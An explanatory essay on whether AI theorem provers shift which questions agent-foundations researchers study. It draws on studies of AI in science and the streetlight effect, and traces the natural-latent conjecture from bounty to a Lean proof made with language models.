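Applying ideas to existing language models is probably the best protection against drift, because somebody has to defend or test the bridging assumption before the idea can be used. But some theory may matter only for systems that don't exist yet, and a group that judged all theory by its use on current models would discard it. Altair might well lose his funding under such a rule.

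Resolution's size also changes the incentives Wentworth described. Researchers on secure salaries have less need to produce a theorem quickly than those on grants of a few months. But the founding post says the organisation will prepare to raise at least ten times its initial target if it can demonstrate success across many lines of research. Theorems would be an easy way for its leaders to demonstrate that success.

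### The first large result

In October 2026, Resolution published a formal version of Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that a researcher worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan that broke the existing proof into small steps. One agent then directed others, which worked out the mathematics, wrote it in Lean and checked that the project was still on course. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

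The theorem is useful in singular learning theory, Murfet's field, which relates how well a model learns to the shape of the set of its best parameter settings. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and its error is *a*²*b*². The error is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross. If the error is *a*² + *b*² instead, the model has only one best setting. With both parameters between −1 and 1, about 5.6% of settings have an error below 0.0001 in the first model, compared with 0.008% in the second. Training is therefore much more likely to end up near a best setting in the first.

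Real networks have far more complicated crossings. Hironaka's theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that turns them, piece by piece, into simple products like *a*²*b*², for which mathematicians can do the calculation. Resolution says it has already used the new Lean library to extend parts of the theory. It hopes to eventually use the theory to shape what models learn.

This is good evidence that a small team can now formalise very difficult mathematics quickly. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the formal statement was decades old and singular learning theorists already knew they needed it. The AI agents followed a detailed plan and didn't have to invent a definition of an agent. The harder test will come when Resolution's researchers use such a library to predict something they didn't already know about a trained network, or when its agent-foundations group has to decide what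 to prove.

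## Does cheaper help change which questions scientists study?

Strong provers have been around for only a few months, too short a time to see whether agent foundations researchers have changed their questions. But scientists in other fields have used AI for decades, and earlier tools also made some questions easier to study than others. Their experience suggests that such tools do change what people study. However, the clearest shift under AI is modest, and none of the measurements is about provers.

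### Four decades of AI in the natural sciences

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, across 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

There were too many papers to read, so the researchers trained the language model BERT to recognise AI-assisted ones from their titles and abstracts. Experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers, three to a paper. Measured against the majority label, the model had an F1 score of 0.875 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI-assisted papers that the model flagged. The model flagged 310,957 papers in all, or 0.75% of the total.

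Hao and colleagues measured breadth by using another language model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, found the centre of each batch, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was shorter in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

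The paper's abstract loosely describes this as a 4.63% fall in the volume of topics that scientists study. A 4.63% shorter distance doesn't mean 4.63% fewer topics, and one very unusual paper can determine the distance for a whole batch. The finding doesn't depend on outliers alone, though, because a measure of how evenly papers spread across topics also showed that AI papers were more concentrated in every discipline.

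Shared vocabulary might explain part of the result. BERT identifies AI papers by phrases such as "neural network", which these papers share whatever their subject. If the shared phrases also place papers closer together in the 768-dimensional space, AI papers would look somewhat alike even if their scientific subjects were just as varied as those of other papers.

Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. Ten papers that all cite one original form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in nine of those pairs, the engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower among papers citing AI papers, which would mean about seven pairs instead of nine in this example. Scientists were building on the same popular papers without paying much attention to each other's work. However, the papers that cite a given AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those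 that cite a non-AI paper. Individual AI papers therefore don't seem to lead to narrow follow-up work, and the narrowing comes from many scientists starting from the same few papers.

Individual scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years on average to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. This is close to what we would expect if the worry about provers is right, since each person has good reason to do something that leaves the field a little narrower.

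But the study is observational, and ambitious scientists at rich universities may simply have adopted AI first. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers, which makes that explanation less likely. They acknowledge, though, that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

Hao and colleagues' most useful finding for agent foundations may be that scientists' use of AI on a topic depended on how much data was available, and hardly at all on the topic's popularity, the influence of its papers or funders' interest in it. Exact statements might play the same role in agent foundations as data did in those sciences, because a prover needs one before it can start, but this is only an analogy. The study left out mathematics and computer science because so many papers in those fields develop AI methods instead of applying them. Most of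 the AI in its data is older machine learning that finds patterns in measurements. The results for the years since 2023 look similar, but Hao and colleagues call these preliminary.

James Evans, who co-wrote the paper, goes further in sciencenews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, saying that AI tools are "completing" fields much faster than they are generating new ones. He may be right, but the study measured how spread out papers were and how often they cited each other, not how many new fields appeared. The 4.63% difference is also small enough that most scientists may have studied what they would have studied anyway.

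### How a decent option can crowd out a better one

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which giving everyone accurate information makes them all worse off, even though they are all rational.

Five researchers choose among five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15. Everybody picks a project, learns what all the chosen projects were worth, and then picks again. A researcher collects the full value of her project each time, even if others chose it too.

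If nobody knows anything at the start, all the projects look equally good, so the researchers lose nothing by spreading out across them. Each expects 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.6 from the first round. By the second round, they know what all five projects are worth and can move to the best. The chance that at least one is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%, and the chance that the best is worth 6 is 16%, so the second round is worth about 11.0 to each researcher.

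Now suppose a researcher learns at the start that one project is worth 6. She can take it twice and be sure of 12. If she tries an unknown project first, she expects only 3.6 in the first round. In the second, she has a 20% chance of moving to a project worth 15 and can otherwise go back to the 6, so she expects 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. Her expected total is 11.4, which is less than 12.

| What happens | First round | Second round | Total for each researcher |
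|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is known and all five explore | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| One project is known to be worth 6 and all five take it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The same, but one researcher explores (her own payoff) | 3.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |

Exploring would lower her own total payoff by 0.6. It would also raise her four colleagues' second-round payoffs by an average of 1.8 each, or 7.2 in total, but she would get none of that. So nobody explores, and everyone gets 12 instead of 14.6.

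In agent foundations, the known project might be a formal framework in which provers reliably produce respectable theorems, and the unknown ones might be new definitions of an agent. But the model doesn't imply that provers must make things worse. The researcher in the example is only 0.6 short of wanting to explore, so she would explore if a prover added more than that to the value of exploring by making unfamiliar definitions easier to try out. The effect depends on whether provers help more with the familiar framework or with the search for a new one.

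The model also predicts that the problem arises only when the revealed project has middling value. If the project is worth nothing, people avoid it and explore the others, and if it is worth 15, they are right to stop looking.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested these predictions in a preregistered online experiment in December 2024, with 180 participants, mostly students in Vienna. In groups of five, they searched mountains for gems over 20 rounds. Each mountain hid a topaz (60% of the time), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%). A topaz might be worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11, for example. In some rounds, the experimenters showed everyone what one mountain held before the search began.

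Showing a ruby lowered the group's earnings by about 5% compared with showing nothing. In rounds with a diamond to find, it lowered the group's chance of finding one by 56%. Showing a topaz made no significant difference, and showing a diamond raised earnings a great deal. When groups saw a ruby, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. This drop is large but smaller than in the model, where the share falls from 100% to zero, so participants were evidently more willing to explore than the model's researchers.

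Competition weakened the effect. People who can't all profit from the same discovery have a reason to look elsewhere. When at most three people could profit from a mountain, showing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though groups still explored less and probably found fewer diamonds. When only one person could profit, showing a ruby had no significant effect on any outcome.

### Genes that are easy to study in mice

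A game with gems leaves out most of what affects a scientist's choice of topic, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also examined four decades of research on the genetic causes of disease. More than 19,000 human genes code for proteins, and for each disease scientists must decide whether to keep studying a gene that looks promising or try others.

Tangier disease, which leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood, shows how this can go wrong. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1 and spent years following it up. The cause was another gene, ABCA1, which they didn't identify until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disease of the colon, found only weak links, so researchers searched more widely and had the right gene by 1991. The two diseases had a similar number of publications.

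Two diseases are too few to show a pattern, so the study compares thousands. It grades each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of the published evidence, and counts a link in the top tenth as a breakthrough. According to the abstract, diseases whose best lead before 2000 was middling were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those whose early leads were all weak. The introduction adds that a middling lead delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. The results section gives smaller figures in the same direction, 11 points and 1.7 years. The paper also gives the number of diseases as 3,864 in one place and 5,519 in another, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the data.

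One objection is that some diseases may be harder, with middling leads because there is no better gene to find. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists can study some human genes cheaply in laboratory mice, because mice have a version of the same gene. For some diseases, by chance, many of these genes are middling. Of the 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease that have a mouse version, seven are middling, compared with two of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Diseases with more middling genes among those with a mouse version were more likely to get a middling lead early, and they had fewer and later breakthroughs.

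The mice are probably the closest parallel to AI provers in any of this research. They made one group of questions much cheaper to answer, for reasons that had little to do with which questions mattered most for human health. Genes with a mouse version were about 27% more likely to have been studied before 2000, and first appeared in publications 2.6 years earlier. Genes that mice and people share may also be somewhat more important on average, so convenience may not account for the whole difference. Still, this is fairly direct evidence that cheaper help changes the order in which scientists take up questions.

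Finding a middling gene for a disease soon led researchers to explore less. They looked at about 24% fewer new genes for that disease in the years afterward, with no sign of a decline beforehand. Competition mattered here too. A middling early find cut the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points among the quarter of diseases with the fewest research leaders, but made no significant difference among the quarter with the most.

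Agent foundations has very few researchers, which on this evidence should make it more vulnerable. But provers may also increase competition within the field. If anyone with a subscription can prove the obvious variant of a theorem the same day, proving it second will earn very little credit, and researchers who want recognition will have to find something less obvious. In most of science, coming second still earns a fair amount of credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that got there first.

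### What scientists do with language models

Most of this evidence is older than today's language models. The newer studies are more relevant in that respect, but they mostly report what scientists say about their work or which tasks they give to AI, and provide less evidence about which questions scientists end up studying.

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

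A growing backlog means that producing ideas has sped up more than testing them. It doesn't show that the ideas are worse or about different things, and Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the survey hadn't looked at their quality. The equivalent in agent foundations would be a stock of theorems whose bridging assumptions nobody has tested. But a quarter of the scientists surveyed reduced their backlog, so a growing one isn't inevitable.

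In the same survey, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, yet most said that it was making research more ambitious and broadening its agenda. Codreanu thinks both can be true. AI can help a researcher discover that a method from another field applies to her problem, which widens her view of what is possible, but she may still prefer a next project that AI makes easy.

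The scientists' answers about their own work are probably better evidence than their answers about their field, since they know more about why they chose their last project than about how ambitious the whole field is. But people are often poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and someone who chose a safe project may want to blame AI. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also notes that the survey recruited through online panels, so it may include too many heavy users of AI.

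Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions and 48.1% of those with the programming tool Claude Code, although Anthropic estimates that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. These figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), which adds that scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the pattern by saying that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, not on the problems they consider hardest.

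A chemist who uses a tool to analyse her data in an hour instead of a week may go on studying the same reaction. The worry about provers applies only if the saved time changes what she studies next, and we can't tell that from a log of her sessions with the tool.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, offer slightly more direct evidence on how scientists choose questions. They analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists, including mathematicians, sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing took up more than half of the average scientist's messages. But when scientists were exploring new directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. So language models already influence the choice of topic directly, as well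 as by making some topics easier to study. Someone still needs to test whether the models suggest the kind of question that they can answer.

At least one scientist has deliberately chosen problems to suit an AI. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he stopped fighting Claude and let it look for problems it was good at. He built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but not scientifically interesting.

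The results were correct, but nobody had much reason to want them, which is almost exactly what critics of provers expect. Schwartz noticed this and brought in specialists from those fields to steer the work toward questions they cared about. A theorist of idealised agents could do something similar with people who train language models, although nobody knows what an agent is in the way that ecologists know their field's open questions.

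### Mathematics and agent foundations

Evidence from mathematics shows more directly which problems provers solve first. The mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős in a public database. In early 2026, a team at Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 that the database listed as open, and settled 13. Eight of these already had published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

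The first successes were therefore mostly on problems that few people had tried. (Some early solutions also answered a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended.) This is evidence about what provers can solve more than about what mathematicians choose to study. Running a model on 700 problems doesn't stop anyone from working on others, and it resolved a few old questions. The streetlight effect does harm only if someone gives up a better problem to solve easy ones.

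Since the proofs of October and November, a mathematician who wants a prover's help can choose even a well-known, difficult problem, as long as somebody has stated it exactly. That requirement rules out far less in mathematics than in agent foundations.

Nobody seems to have measured whether agent foundations researchers are changing their topics, and individual posts are hard to interpret. For example, *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, posted by transhumanist_atom_understander on 28 November 2026, takes up a toy problem in which programs play a game once and can read each other's source code. MIRI researchers had run a tournament in which such programs cooperated if they could prove a certain statement about the other player, and otherwise defected. The author disliked the rule of defecting when no proof is found, because a real program would have to stop searching at some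 arbitrary proof length, and proposed a different kind of search.

MIRI published the tournament in 2014, when no AI could have done the proofs, so the post's topic is no sign of drift, even though provers are good at this kind of mathematics about idealised agents. The author returned to the topic because of dissatisfaction with a definition, and defenders of agent foundations hope researchers will spend their time on definitions. The researcher in *What comes with cheap math?* is also evidence against drift, because he put off several likely theorems to check whether his model of trust was any good. But these two people write carefully about their choices and may not be typical.

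A proper measurement would be fairly simple to design. Someone could collect agent foundations posts from before and after the autumn of 2026, remove the dates, and have several readers judge whether each post starts from a question about trained systems or from a toy problem. The people who wrote the posts could report whether an AI prover did the proofs.

The field is so small that this comparison would be slow to detect a drift. Suppose half of the earlier posts start from toy problems and the share then rises to 60%. With 100 posts from each period, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 7 percentage points, so a rise of 10 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, the readers would need about 385 posts from each period. By the time agent foundations had produced that many, a drift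 of this size could have been under way for years. A quicker method would be to ask researchers now, and again in a year, which projects they have put aside since they started using provers.

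## A conjecture about shared concepts, from bounty to machine proof

Nobody has measured drift across agent foundations, but one of its conjectures has an unusually well-documented history. In April 2025 John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of it. They published their own proof in August, and two other researchers soon found a fatal error in it. A year later, Lorell used language models to produce a proof that Lean accepted. Both critics and defenders of provers can find support in this history, and the mathematics is simple enough to follow.

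### When two minds share a concept

The motivating question is when people can translate one mind's concepts into another's. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) hopes that researchers will one day look through the concepts inside an AI, find one that describes a good goal, and direct the AI toward that goal. They could do this only if some of the AI's concepts corresponded to their own.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a difficulty that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal parts, so two minds could agree about everything they observe and still have no concepts in common. In practice, though, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things it might refer to. Separately trained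 neural networks also appear to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee that convergence.

A card game shows their answer. A machine picks one of the four suits at random, then draws one card of that suit from each of two packs. Call the cards *X* and *Y*. Anyone can see the cards, but a mind that models the game will probably also use a *latent*, an unobserved quantity that explains them. The obvious one is the suit, which has two useful properties:

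- Mediation: for somebody who knows the suit, seeing *X* provides no further information about *Y*. The suit accounts for everything the cards have in common.
- Redundancy: either card alone is enough to tell the suit.

A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The cards' colour is redundant but doesn't mediate, since a player who knows that both cards are red can still learn from *X* whether *Y* is a heart or a diamond. The exact identity of *X* mediates but isn't redundant, because nobody can work it out from *Y*.

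Wentworth and Lorell proved that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose an AI explains the card game in its own bizarre way. If its latent accounts for everything the two cards have in common, that latent determines the suit, so someone who understood the AI well enough could translate "hearts" into its terms.

They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI might use either card *X* or card *Y* as its latent, because each one trivially mediates. A concept that translates into both must be readable from each card alone, which is the redundancy condition.

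Real examples are only approximate, so the theorem has to tolerate small errors. The LessWrong post *stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* shows how to prove such a version in a few lines. Let *M* be a latent that nearly mediates and *R* one that is nearly redundant. Then

H(*R*|*M*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*|*M*) + H(*R*|*X*) + H(*R*|*Y*)

H(*R*|*M*) is the uncertainty about *R*, in bits, that remains for somebody who knows *M*. I(*X*;*Y*|*M*) is the information that *X* still gives about *Y* to somebody who knows *M*. To see why the inequality holds, suppose somebody who knows *M* looks at *X*. They are left with at most H(*R*|*X*) bits of uncertainty about *R*. But they could have learned nearly the same thing about *R* from *Y*, so most of what they learned is information that *X* and *Y* share beyond *M*, and they share little beyond *M* if *M* nearly mediates.

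For example, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Let *R* be whichever side came up more often in the first batch. Somebody who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell what *R* was, because the batches usually agree unless the coin is almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if all biases are equally likely, the remaining uncertainty about *R* averages 0.058 bits. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so somebody who knows the bias also has at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about *R* on average.

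Their standard physical example is a gas. Two distant parts of it have the same temperature, and collisions between molecules quickly scramble nearly everything else the two parts might have had in common. Any mind that predicts the gas well, even an alien one, should therefore have a concept equivalent to temperature.

Natural latents don't always exist. An earlier post, also titled *Natural Latents*, points out that two flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because one flip isn't enough to identify the bias. The theorem also assumes that both minds make the same predictions about the observables, divide them up in the same way, and use latents that explain everything the observables have in common. To apply the theorem to a language model, a researcher would have to show that something inside the network fits this description at least roughly. The paper doesn't test these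 bridging assumptions.

### Concepts with noise in them

Suppose a player's latent in the card game is the suit together with the result of an unrelated coin flip. This latent still mediates, and both cards provide the same information about it, since each reveals the suit and neither reveals anything about the coin. But nobody could translate it, because no other player's latent determines how the coin landed.

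This is a natural latent under Wentworth and Lorell's original definition, now called *stochastic*, but not under the *deterministic* definition above. Both definitions use the same mediation error, I(*X*;*Y*|*V*), where *V* is the latent, but they measure redundancy differently.

The stochastic redundancy errors are I(*V*;*X*|*Y*) and I(*V*;*Y*|*X*). I(*V*;*X*|*Y*) is how much *X* adds to what somebody who has seen *Y* already knows about *V*, and I(*V*;*Y*|*X*) is how much *Y* adds for somebody who has seen *X*. The deterministic errors are H(*V*|*X*) and H(*V*|*Y*), the total uncertainty about *V* for somebody who has seen only *X* or only *Y*. In bits, the card game gives these results:

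| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors, added | Deterministic redundancy errors, added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact identity of *X* | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Suit and a coin flip | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The deterministic errors are never smaller than the stochastic ones, because a second card can't remove more uncertainty than there is. So every good deterministic latent is also a good stochastic one. The conjecture is that, in the other direction, a good deterministic latent exists whenever a good stochastic one does.

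When the errors are exactly zero, the answer is yes, and proving it is easy. In the card game, the player just drops the coin. With small errors, it can be unclear where the useful part of a concept ends and the noise begins. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists"), the August 2025 post with Wentworth and Lorell's proof, suggested an everyday example. In cold weather your mirror fogs up and you get goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperature, then once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, and the temperature explains why the two go together. But you can't tell the exact temperature from either. The deterministic latent would be roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror".

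There may not be such a clear place to cut. In the earlier example of two batches of coin flips, the latent could be the coin's exact bias, written in binary. Either batch is enough to work out the first few digits but not the later ones. If the latent keeps too many digits, the flips don't determine it, and if it keeps too few, it doesn't fully explain why the batches are alike. The conjecture implies that a reasonable compromise always exists.

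In the form that Lorell eventually proved, the conjecture states that there is a single number *C* that works for all observables with finitely many possible values. For any latent *V*, however noisy, some function *G* of *X* and *Y* satisfies

I(*X*;*Y*|*G*) + H(*G*|*X*) + H(*G*|*Y*) ≤ *C* × [I(*X*;*Y*|*V*) + I(*V*;*X*|*Y*) + I(*V*;*Y*|*X*)]

*G* is a function of what anyone can observe, so it adds no randomness of its own. If the conjecture is true, researchers can work with deterministic latents alone and lose at most a factor of *C* in accuracy.

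This matters because the translation theorem is much weaker for stochastic latents. It needs the extra assumption that the two minds' latents are connected only through the observables, and even then it doesn't show that one mind's latent is a function of the other's. In the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell call an earlier paper of theirs mediocre, mainly because it used stochastic latents and needed an ugly caveat throughout. They had kept the stochastic definition because they worried the cleaner one would apply to too few real cases.

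### The bounty and the first proof

Wentworth and Lorell announced the bounty on 21 April 2025. They wanted a proof that if a stochastic latent has errors of at most ε, there is a deterministic one with errors of roughly ε, and said 2ε or 3ε would be fine. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones.

Nobody claimed the money. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of the next four months on the problem themselves, and said it was holding up the rest of their research. On 22 August they posted a proof with a factor of 9 and closed the bounty. They expected to largely abandon stochastic latents and to use the result as the foundation for nearly all their later work on natural latents. Readers congratulated them, including one who had begun to doubt that the research programme was making progress.

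Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had meant to try for the bounty as practice with this kind of proof. Since a proof now existed, they decided to work through it and try to improve on the 9. It took them about 20 hours to find the flaw (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

One step of the proof used an approximation for the distance between two probability distributions that is accurate when the ratio between corresponding probabilities is close to 1. The proof relied on making the probabilities very small to ensure this, but it shrank both at the same rate, which leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, 0.0004 and 0.0001 differ by only 0.0003, but one is still four times the other.

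Harwood and Gillen also found numerical examples in which this step multiplied the error more than tenfold. They first assumed these were rounding errors, and one of them spent a day searching the code for the cause. A software library they were using did have a bug, but it didn't explain the examples. With Lorell's help, they found cases in which the error grew without limit, so no constant, however large, could make the step valid.

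The theorem about translation was unaffected, because its proof doesn't use the conjecture. But Wentworth and Lorell had just rewritten their paper around deterministic latents, believing that this lost no generality, and they had to add a note that the question was still open. The faulty step had survived months of work by two people who knew the subject very well, but Lean would have rejected it as soon as anyone tried to formalise it.

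Harwood and Gillen kept working on the conjecture part-time, and by January 2026 they were fairly sure it was true. They had run tens of hours of automated searches for the worst case, and the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

An example with that ratio is simple enough to check by hand. Let *X* be a fair coin flip, and let *Y* be a copy of *X* with an 11% chance of being wrong. *X* and *Y* share 0.5 bits of information, and anyone who sees one has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the other. If *G* is a constant, it explains none of the information they share, so its total error is 0.5. If *G* is *X* itself, it explains all of it, but someone who sees only *Y* has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about *G*, so the total is again 0.5, and no other function gives a lower total.

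A noisy latent *V* can do much better than this. When *X* and *Y* agree, *V* takes their shared value with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, *V* is a fresh coin flip. The mediation error is then about 0.07 and the two redundancy errors are about 0.10 each. These add up to 0.275, and 0.5/0.275 is 1.82.

Harwood and Gillen couldn't turn this evidence into a proof. One of their plans used three functions that are always available: a constant, a copy of *X* and a copy of *Y*. They hoped to show that no noisy latent could do much better than the best of the three. A commenter pointed out that this can't be true in general, and the card game shows why. The suit has no error, but all three functions have errors of at least 2 bits, because the two cards have 2 bits in common and each leaves 3.7 bits of uncertainty about the other.

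In the same post, Harwood and Gillen suggested that the problem would make a good test case and that an automated prover might solve it within a year or two; one did so seven months later.

### A proof with a constant of 1,771

Lorell spent about a month trying different ways to use language models to write and prove mathematics in Lean. On 11 August 2026 he announced a complete proof of the conjecture with *C* = 1,771. He didn't write the proof out in ordinary prose, joking that it wasn't fit for company, and he didn't try to explain where 1,771 came from.

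This still took persistence and some skill. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Claude Fable to prove the same thing, then a week trying to formalize the result in Lean. The model found and repaired flaws in its argument dozens of times, until the researcher could no longer tell how much of it was real and gave up.

A proof can also be valid without proving what its author intended, and several readers raised this possibility. One of them had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, before Lorell's announcement. With a small amount of connecting code, Lorell's proof also proved that version. The reader then ran the proof through a stricter checker, designed to resist proofs that exploit weaknesses in the usual process. Two people could still have misunderstood the conjecture in the same way, but this is much better evidence than rechecking Lorell's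 own definitions would have been.

The bounty was about the largest of the three errors, while Lorell's theorem is about their sum. Since the sum is at most three times the largest, his theorem also settles the bounty's version, though with a constant of up to 5,313.

A constant this large makes the theorem useless in many cases. Suppose *X* and *Y* are coin flips and a stochastic latent has a total error of only 0.001 bits. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.771 bits. But a constant function already has a total error of at most 1 bit for any two coin flips, so the theorem adds nothing. If *C* were 2, the guarantee would be 0.002 bits.

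Lorell and several others worked to reduce the constant. Claude Fable got it down to 698, and further work brought it to 96. The contributor who announced that figure thought single digits weren't far off. Meanwhile, others worked on how low it could go. Lorell's numerical tests had suggested about 1.838, close to Harwood and Gillen's figure. Another contributor then showed that it had to be at least 1.948, so the best possible constant is between that and 96.

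Lorell's reason for this was that if the true constant is about 2, a proof that only reached 500 would probably work by mechanisms that reveal little about the problem. A proof that came close to the true value would probably have to use whatever makes the conjecture true. The researcher who had given up on Claude Fable promised to spend as long as it took to understand such a proof.

Another contributor, working mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a constant that depends on how many there are. The contributor noticed that the first version covered a weaker form of redundancy than intended, and then proved the stronger form too.

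### A stronger version that turned out to be false

The contributor who extended the theorem disliked adding the three errors together, because a sum lets *G* do worse than *V* at mediation and make up for it on redundancy. They wanted a stronger theorem in which *G* mediates at least as well as *V* and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times *V*'s. Another participant posted a counterexample that Claude Opus 5 had found.

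Let *X* be a fair bit, and let *Y* be a copy of *X* that is wrong with probability *q* = 0.1. *X* and *Y* share 0.531 bits of information, and knowing one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other. The latent *V* reveals *X* with probability λ, regardless of the values of *X* and *Y*, and is blank otherwise.

*V* explains nothing when it is blank, so its mediation error is (1 − λ) × 0.531. One redundancy error is zero, because someone who has seen *X* learns nothing more about *V* from *Y*. The other is λ × 0.469, because someone who has seen *Y* learns something new from *V* only when *V* isn't blank.

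*G* now has to mediate at least as well as this. A constant has a mediation error of 0.531, which is too much however small λ is, so *G* can't give all four possible outcomes the same label. We can place these outcomes at the corners of a square so that the two ends of each side have the same value of *X* or the same value of *Y*. If *G* labels the ends of a side differently, the value they share doesn't determine *G*, which adds 0.2345 bits to its redundancy errors. The label must change on at least two sides, because going around the square leads back to the starting label. The redundancy errors of *G* therefore total at least 2 × 0.2345 = 0.469 bits, and copying *X* achieves this minimum.

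| λ | Redundancy errors of *V* | Lowest possible for *G* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2345 | 0.469 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0469 | 0.469 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.00469 | 0.469 | 100 |

The ratio is always 1/λ. No constant can be large enough for every λ, so the stronger version is false.

The example doesn't contradict the theorem Lorell proved. *V* is a random mixture of two functions, a constant and a copy of *X*, and its total error is the weighted average of theirs, (1 − λ) × 0.531 + λ × 0.469. That average can't be lower than 0.469, the total error of copying *X*, and it is slightly higher for every λ below 1.

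Claude also pointed out that the stronger version fails only narrowly. If *G* may mediate even slightly worse than *V*, the constant function becomes acceptable once λ is small enough, and the ratio no longer grows without limit. The contributor accepted the counterexample, which had refuted a plausible conjecture before anyone spent months trying to prove it, and started on a weaker version along these lines. Defenders of agent foundations hope researchers will use AI this way, to test ideas as well as prove them.

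### Was it a good problem to work on?

The contributor who proposed the stronger version admitted using a great many tokens on the conjecture, which they found a fun challenge but did not think particularly important for the wider study of natural abstractions. This is close to what critics of provers expect, since the problem was exactly stated, a machine could check any progress, and people could compete to lower the constant. Someone set up a prediction market on how low the constant would go by the end of September.

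However, the contributor had spent few hours of their own on it. If the model would otherwise have sat idle, working on a less important problem used little besides computing. Another participant had tried the conjecture to use up a weekly allowance of tokens. The loss would be greater if the people who know most about natural latents had put aside a better question, but nobody involved has said that this happened.

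The first proof was also nearly useless for understanding the conjecture. One reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement seemed to have no simple proof. Perhaps mathematicians lack a theory in which the proof would be short, or perhaps the conjecture is unnatural. Lorell didn't know, and he hadn't gone over the details of the proof carefully. At that point, people would have learned more from Harwood and Gillen's failed attempt, because those two had found out which noisy latents are hardest to replace. The work on the constant may fix this if it ends in a proof that people can read.

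The choice of problem is harder to attribute to provers. Wentworth and Lorell posed the conjecture in early 2025 because the stochastic definition was making their theory worse, and they expected a person to prove it. They then spent months working on it by hand. The proof lets them use the cleaner definition with a known limit on what they lose, which is roughly what they had wanted from the start. It also replaced a published argument that was wrong.

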